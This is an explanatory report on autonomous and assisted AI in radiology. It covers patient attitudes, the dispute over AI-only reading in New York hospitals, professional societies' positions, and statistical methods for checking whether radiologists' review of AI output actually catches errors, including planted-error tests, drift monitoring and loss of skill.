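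Patients can make choices about AI only if they are told it is being used. According to AuntMinnie's *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports*, the published results of the Dublin survey show that 96% of patients wanted to know when AI helps report their images, and more than half wanted to give written consent. Silverberg reports that fewer than 10% chose posters or leaflets, although the researchers had expected patients to accept them.

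The share of American adults open to AI in health care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026 (Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center, 2026), so hospitals cannot assume that the public will become more accepting with time.

### Delay, cost and the dispute in New York

When radiologists must review AI reports on normal scans, they have less time to read abnormal ones. If a patient with cancer waits weeks for a report as a result, the review requirement has harmed him, though a count of AI errors won't include his case.

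Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, made a version of this argument at a public forum on 25 March 2026. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", he said, if hospitals were willing to take on the regulations. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists with AI*, he wants AI to read breast screening scans first and radiologists to check the abnormal ones. He expects this to save money and let more women be screened. Sandra Scott, who heads a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, said it would be "a game-changer".

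David Lubarsky, the head of another New York hospital network, told the same audience that his system's AI is "actually better than human beings". He said that for women not considered high-risk, a negative result is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Radiology Business gives no source for this figure. That error rate would be impressive if 60 in 10,000 of the women had cancer, because the AI would have missed only about 3 of the 60, but much less so if only 10 had it. A hospital would also need to follow the women for a year or two to know how many negative results were wrong.

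Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that any attempt at AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". That is plausible if AI replaced radiologists altogether. It is too sweeping if AI only cleared normal examinations, because in the large outpatient study of chest X-rays, none of the examinations the software wrongly cleared had critical findings. Katz also overstated his case, since radiologists would still read every mammogram the software flagged under his plan. American mammography law would have to change before the plan could take effect. Doctors Council (2026), a union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, said it was deeply disappointed and would ask him to clarify.

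Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, disputed the savings at the April meeting of the American Roentgen Ray Society, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. His system has an annual budget of $9.2 billion and expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Radiologists' labour costs less than 1% of the budget, or under $92 million, so replacing them all would cover less than 8% of the deficit. Letting AI clear some normal scans would save only a fraction of that, and the system would still have to pay for the software. This answers the claim about money well but doesn't address Katz's point about access, since a hospital can be unable to recruit radiologists even when it can afford them.

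The access argument is stronger when patients wait longer. Suppose 10,000 chest X-rays are in a four-week queue and 100 of them show cancer. AI clears 2,000 X-rays, including one of the cancers by mistake. The other 99 patients with cancer each wait about 5.6 days less, a total of 554 days. The patient with the missed cancer may be diagnosed a year late. AI saves more days than it loses, but a year's delay can make a curable cancer fatal, and a delay of five or six days rarely does. If the queue were six months long, each of the 99 would wait about 36 days less, which could change some of their outcomes.

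A hospital could also use AI to move the suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue and still have a radiologist read them all. Most of the 99 would then get their results sooner. But if more scans arrive each month than radiologists can read, some patients at the back may wait indefinitely.

Where radiologists are scarce, a scan without an AI report may be read by a doctor with little training in imaging, or not read at all. Software that is worse than a radiologist could still be an improvement. The World Health Organization accepted this reasoning for one disease in 2021, when it recommended that software could replace human readers of chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening for people aged 15 and over. Patients with a suspicious X-ray then have a laboratory test, which identifies false alarms.

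General reporting has no such test for most findings, and a place with few radiologists also has few people who could notice if software trained in Europe or America performs badly on local patients. According to News Ghana, the Ghana Association of Radiologists warned in 2026 that diagnostic centres issuing AI reports without authorisation from a licensed doctor must stop immediately or face legal consequences. The warning suggests that some centres already do this, although the article names none, nor does it identify who would read those scans if the centres stopped. A regulator should consider that when deciding whether to close such a service or require it to have a sample of its reports checked.

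### What professional bodies have asked for

The ACR and RSNA set out the American profession's case against autonomous AI in a letter to the FDA on 30 June 2020, responding to a workshop the agency had held that February (ACR and RSNA, 2020). Ridley summarises their objections in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. Scanners and scanning methods vary between hospitals, software often does poorly on unfamiliar patients, and nobody had a reliable way to make sure it kept working over time. The two organisations thought AI would have to be as safe as the doctors it replaced, including in using context and detecting secondary findings, and that this was "a long way off". They asked the FDA to wait until hospitals had used the existing software widely under supervision.

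The letter did support one autonomous use. AI could look for chronic conditions such as emphysema, fatty liver and osteoporosis on scans done for other reasons, and send the results straight to the patient's care team. Radiologists often notice these conditions, but the information is easy to overlook in the report. A missed case would leave the patient no worse off, which makes this use safer than letting AI clear scans. It also takes no work away from radiologists.

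Large trials have appeared since 2020, as has a commercial product for autonomous chest X-ray reporting in Europe. The ACR has also built part of what it said was missing, a registry called Assess-AI that checks software's output against radiologists' reports and shows each hospital how its results compare with others' (ACR, 2026). But the registry needs a radiologist's report, so it couldn't by itself monitor AI that reports without a radiologist.

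The ACR remains strict about who may use AI. In 2026 its council approved a practice parameter, written with SIIM, which recommends that only licensed physicians use AI, and only if they could do the same reading without it and can judge whether its output is right. The parameter advises against permanently storing AI results or passing them on unless such a physician has incorporated them into the report. It holds practices and their physicians responsible for the care they give with AI. Its recommendations don't set a legal standard.

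The Royal College of Radiologists is more open to change. In January 2026 it said autonomous AI was neither permitted nor well supported by evidence in Britain, but thought it could eventually play a greater role in diagnosis. It says the evidence should be stronger the more autonomous the software is and the more serious the consequences for patients. The *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) from the Australian and New Zealand college, RANZCR, supports keeping a human in the loop. The same year, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published a joint statement that included ways to assess whether a tool might be suitable for autonomous use, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI*.

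### Who gains from each answer

Radiologists have an interest in a rule that every scan needs a radiologist. An affiliate of the American College of Radiology (ACR) has a fund to fight "scope creep", the takeover of radiologists' work by other professions. The ACR would also gain from rules on monitoring AI software. When an AI company asked the FDA to let some detection and triage software skip clearance before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards, ACR's *The Long-Range Nature of Informatics* recommended the college's own registry for the monitoring.

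The company had at least as much to gain, since it could have sold products sooner and with less scrutiny. The FDA denied the petition in April 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Week in Review* (2026). Hospital managers such as Katz and Lubarsky also have an interest, because their organisations pay radiologists. The savings would appear in their budgets immediately, while a missed cancer might not be discovered for years.

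None of this makes anyone's argument wrong. Radiologists would notice the software's failures before a finance director did, and a manager sees the patients who can't get an appointment. It is more useful to ask what evidence would change each side's mind. Under the Royal College's principle, stronger evidence could justify more autonomy. The ACR's definition of a suitable user requires a licensed physician, so software could not qualify however accurate it became, though the ACR says it will revise the document as AI develops.

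Vendors and managers who want to remove the reviewer can also show that they believe the software is safer than a radiologist, by publishing how many cancers it misses in their own patients and accepting liability for the reports it issues alone. If a vendor wants its software used without review but insists in its contract that a doctor remains responsible for every result, it is asking the doctor to bear a risk it won't take.

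## Checking that human review works

A hospital that requires a radiologist to approve every AI report may still not know whether she catches the software's mistakes. To find out, it has to measure how many wrong outputs she corrects and how many correct ones she makes worse. How often she agrees with the AI is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't measure either of these.

### Why the agreement rate misleads

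Suppose AI writes 1,000 reports and 950 are right. A perfect reviewer rejects the 50 wrong ones and so agrees with the AI 95% of the time, while a reviewer who signs without looking agrees 100% of the time.

| Reviewer | Wrong reports rejected (of 50) | Correct reports rejected (of 950) | Agreement | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Catches half the errors | 25 | 0 | 97.5% | 25 |
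| Catches half the errors but adds her own | 25 | 25 | 95% | 50 |
| Never looks | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 |

The reviewer who adds her own errors agrees with the AI exactly as often as the perfect reviewer does, but patients get as many wrong reports as they would without any review.

Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology (ACR) registry, has the same weakness. According to the ACR, it compares the software's output with labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. If the radiologists saw the AI's output before writing those reports, the labels aren't independent of it, and a department that accepted every AI result without checking it would score highest. Hospitals can still use the registry to find disagreements and investigate them. It covers 12 uses of AI so far, including detecting brain haemorrhage and lung clots. In July 2026 the ACR was still working on adding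 software that drafts reports.

### Five routine checks

In the example department from the first section, software classes 80 of 200 chest X-rays a day as normal, and a radiologist approves every result. The quantities below are only a starting point.

| Check | Quantity | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist records her view before she sees the AI's | 50 random cases a month | How carefully she reads the other cases |
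| Log of edits and overrides | Every case | Errors that both she and the AI make |
| Reading time | Every case | Whether she was looking at the images |
| Comparison with later diagnoses | Every patient who has one | Misses in patients who have no further tests |
| Second radiologist re-reads cases the AI cleared | 20 random cases a week | Very rare errors, or ones the second reader also misses |

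For the first check, the reading software should lock her answer before it displays the AI's. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, which pools studies of lung nodules on CT, found that reviewing the software's marks after an independent reading added about 78 seconds per case, though chance could explain the difference. At that rate, 50 cases a month would take an extra 65 minutes. If she and the AI disagree on 8% of them, the department sees only four disagreements a month. It will need about a year of pooled results from all its radiologists to judge whether they are usually right to change their answers.

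Radiologists may also improve because they look twice. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists always read the X-rays first without software and then with it, and the researchers did not correct for this order. A department can measure the effect of rereading by having radiologists reread some cases without AI.

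The log should record which finding changed, because the number of words changed is a poor measure of how much an edit matters. Deleting "no" from "no pneumothorax" changes one word and may save a life, while style edits can change half the draft without altering a finding.

Average reading times can hide the problem too. If a radiologist averages 90 seconds per report, she could be spending 170 seconds on half of them and 10 on the others. If she takes 10 seconds to approve the report on a CT scan with several hundred slices, she hasn't searched the scan. Taking three minutes is much weaker evidence that she has, since she may have been on the phone.

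Checking review against later diagnoses can overstate its sensitivity, because those diagnoses come from biopsies, operations and follow-up scans, which patients with a normal report have less often. Suppose 100 patients have a cancer that is visible on the X-ray. Reviewers find 85, and only 5 of the other 15 patients return to the same hospital within a year. The hospital then knows of 90 cancers and calculates a sensitivity of 94%, although the true figure is 85%. A regional cancer registry, where one exists, can supply the missing ten.

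The radiologist who re-reads cleared cases shouldn't know that the AI and a colleague have already called them normal, so the department should mix them with abnormal ones. If she finds no misses in 300 cleared cases, which takes 15 weeks, the department can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1% (3 / 300). Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 cases and nearly three years. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a faster way to find errors: software compares the radiologist's report with what it detects on the image and raises an alert only if they conflict. For cases the AI has cleared, this software would have to be a different program from that AI. The department would still need the random sample to estimate how often errors occur.

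### Planting errors

Because the AI is usually right, the routine checks produce few errors to learn from. A department can test its reviewers on more errors by mixing preselected wrong outputs with correct ones and counting how many of the wrong ones they catch.

Suppose it plants 60 errors among 540 correct outputs and reviewers catch 45, or 75%. The formula used earlier for surveys gives a margin of error of 11 percentage points, but the Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives a range of 63% to 84%. If the AI makes 500 errors a year, about 125 would get past review, though the number could be from about 80 to 185.

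The department also has to count the correct outputs that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors. It should break down the results by type of error.

| Type of planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Invented finding | 19 of 20 |
| Unsupported wording, such as "unchanged" | 16 of 20 |
| Omitted finding | 10 of 20 |

In this example, radiologists missed half of the omissions, which the overall figure of 75% doesn't show. Requiring them to search the images before they open the draft would remedy this. Senior staff should take the test too, since wrong AI output can mislead even experienced readers.

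Sixty errors are too few to rank radiologists or to show a modest improvement. If ten radiologists see six errors each, the true catch rate of one who catches three could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If reviewers catch 52 of 60 after a training course, the rise of 12 percentage points has a margin of error of 14 points. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many errors.

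The most realistic errors to plant are ones the software has made. But a department's collection will consist mainly of errors that somebody caught, which are probably easier to spot than the ones everybody missed, so the department should add errors that were discovered only through later diagnoses. A joint statement from several radiology societies, summarised by Diagnostic Imaging, advises departments to consider how easily users can detect and correct an AI model's errors and how much harm the errors could do. The planted set should therefore include dangerous errors as well as common ones.

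To protect patients, the department should never alter the AI's output on a scan that someone is waiting for. It can use old scans with known diagnoses, under invented names and patient numbers. The safest way to show them is in a separate copy of the reading system that cannot send reports to a ward. Radiologists will know it is a test, though, and will probably look harder than usual, so the result is likely to be better than in routine work. At three minutes each, 600 cases would also take them 30 hours.

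Planting errors in the real worklist is more realistic and takes only three hours, because radiologists read the correct outputs as part of the day's work anyway. The risks are greater, though. Real patients wait while a radiologist reads an invented case, a false report could enter the hospital's records, and she might phone a ward about a patient who doesn't exist. The department should block reports with the invented patients' numbers from leaving radiology, tell her about the error as soon as she signs the report or picks up the phone, and suspend the test when the queue is long. Staff should know beforehand that planted cases will appear, but not when.

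### When scanners, patients or software change

Drift is a gradual decline in an AI model's performance, which can happen when the images it receives change. The table uses the first section's example of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had the disease, and software with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| Situation | Scans flagged | Share of flags that are right | Patients with disease cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
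| At the start | 270 | 33% | 10 |
| Twice as many patients have the disease | 340 | 53% | 20 |
| New scanner lowers specificity to 72% | 342 | 26% | 10 |
| New scanner lowers sensitivity to 70% | 250 | 28% | 30 |

Sicker patients and a drop in specificity raise the number of flags by almost the same amount, so the department has to check how many flags are correct to tell them apart. The most dangerous change is a drop in sensitivity, which triples the misses but reduces the flags by only 20, so it could look like a quiet month. After such a drop, re-reading 20 cleared scans a week would find three or four misses a month instead of about one, and the department might need two or three months to be sure the increase wasn't chance.

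It can act sooner if it tests the software whenever it knows something has changed. In the version of its practice parameter that went to its council, the ACR asks vendors to warn customers before installing a new version and practices to retrain their staff afterwards. It also expects medical physicists to help assess the effect of new equipment and protocols. Running the same set of old scans through each new version will reveal many faults in an update, but finding a problem with a new scanner requires images from that scanner.

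The ACR also wants practices to monitor subgroups of patients, because average performance can hide a serious failure in one group. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a large study in which chest X-ray models missed disease more often in women and Black patients than in others. In its practice parameter, the ACR asks practices to decide in advance who may switch a program off. Its specific suggestions for when to do so, such as after a sustained rise in the share of results that radiologists override, all concern children, so a department has to write its own rules for adults.

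Reviewers can change too. Radiologists using the lung clot software described earlier rejected far fewer of its flags after the first year, and the logs alone couldn't show why. Repeating the planted-error test each year with new errors of similar difficulty would help, because the result doesn't depend on how accurate the software has become.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer can correct AI only if she can still read a scan without it. Many doctors fear that AI will erode this ability, but there is little direct evidence that it does. The best-known measurement comes from another specialty.

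*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured loss of skill, a study of colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Allowing for the margin of error, the fall was between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

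The centres did not assign patients at random, so the season or the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. If doctors used AI mainly on patients likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without AI would have had fewer to find. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but it needs confirming elsewhere. Guiding a camera through the bowel is also very different from reading an X-ray.

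The fear is much better documented. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 doctors across specialties in January and early February. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026), 88% were at least slightly concerned about loss of skill and 70% worried about current students and trainees, but only 28% were concerned about themselves. Trainees may be at greater risk, or doctors may overestimate their own resistance. Many may also have had other kinds of software in mind, since AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* (2026) reports that doctors in the survey mostly used AI to summarise research and write clinical notes.

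When triage software moves a scan to the top of the worklist, a trainee knows before opening it that it probably shows an emergency, so she loses the chance to search it without a hint. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a mammography experiment in which trainees were about 80% accurate when the AI was right and 20% accurate when it was wrong. This shows that they relied on the AI, but it doesn't show that they learned less because of it.

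Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (*Upskilling or deskilling?*, 2025) had eight trainees grade lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on request and with AI built into the workflow. A study of eight people doing one grading task can't settle whether AI harms training, but a teaching hospital could run the same comparison. It should also test the trainees without AI several months later, to find out whether those who did well with the software learned to read X-rays or only to follow its output.

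To check qualified radiologists, a department can schedule sessions without AI and compare their accuracy from year to year. These sessions would also give them practice for when AI is unavailable, which the ACR asks practices to plan for. A small test won't detect a small decline, however. The Polish researchers needed over 1,400 procedures to measure a fall of 6 percentage points, and a department that tests ten radiologists on 20 abnormal scans each would probably miss a fall of that size.

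### The American College of Radiology's accreditation programme

On 1 December 2026 the ACR announced what it calls the world's first accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the programme will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027 and assess areas including governance, security, staff training, testing before use and monitoring afterwards. It covers products that the FDA regulates and some AI that it doesn't. The ACR's council may still have to approve the programme, since AuntMinnie's *SIIM* cites a 2025 paper that gave spring 2027 as the expected approval date.

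The programme follows ARCH-AI, a recognition scheme that the American College of Radiology (ACR) launched in 2024 and plans to retire, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. Facilities in the scheme attest to their own compliance, according to the ACR's *ARCH-AI*, so an outside assessment should be harder to pass.

The new programme builds on the practice parameter, which recommends that each practice:

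- set up a governance group that includes an imaging doctor and excludes the vendor from decisions about its own product
- keep an inventory of its AI, with versions and test results
- test software on its own scans, against targets it has set in advance
- report regularly on accuracy and drift
- log when radiologists accept, reject or override the AI's output

This requires a practice to measure how the software performs on its own patients, but it mostly tests the software and the organisation around it. The ACR says that only doctors who can judge whether the output is right should use AI, yet the practice parameter doesn't require any test of that ability, either with planted errors or by having radiologists record their opinion before seeing the AI's output. A log of when users override the AI comes closest to testing human review. What appears to be an earlier ACR draft said only that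 practices "may" monitor how often this happens, to find people who need training or software that performs badly. The later text recommends keeping the log, but it can't show whether a radiologist who agreed with the AI had checked its output.

The pilot would be a good place for such a test. If each of the ten sites planted 60 errors and reviewers caught 450 of the 600, the range would narrow to between 71% and 78%, provided the sites performed alike. If they didn't, the ACR would learn which sites' reviewers catch the most errors and could study how those reviewers work.
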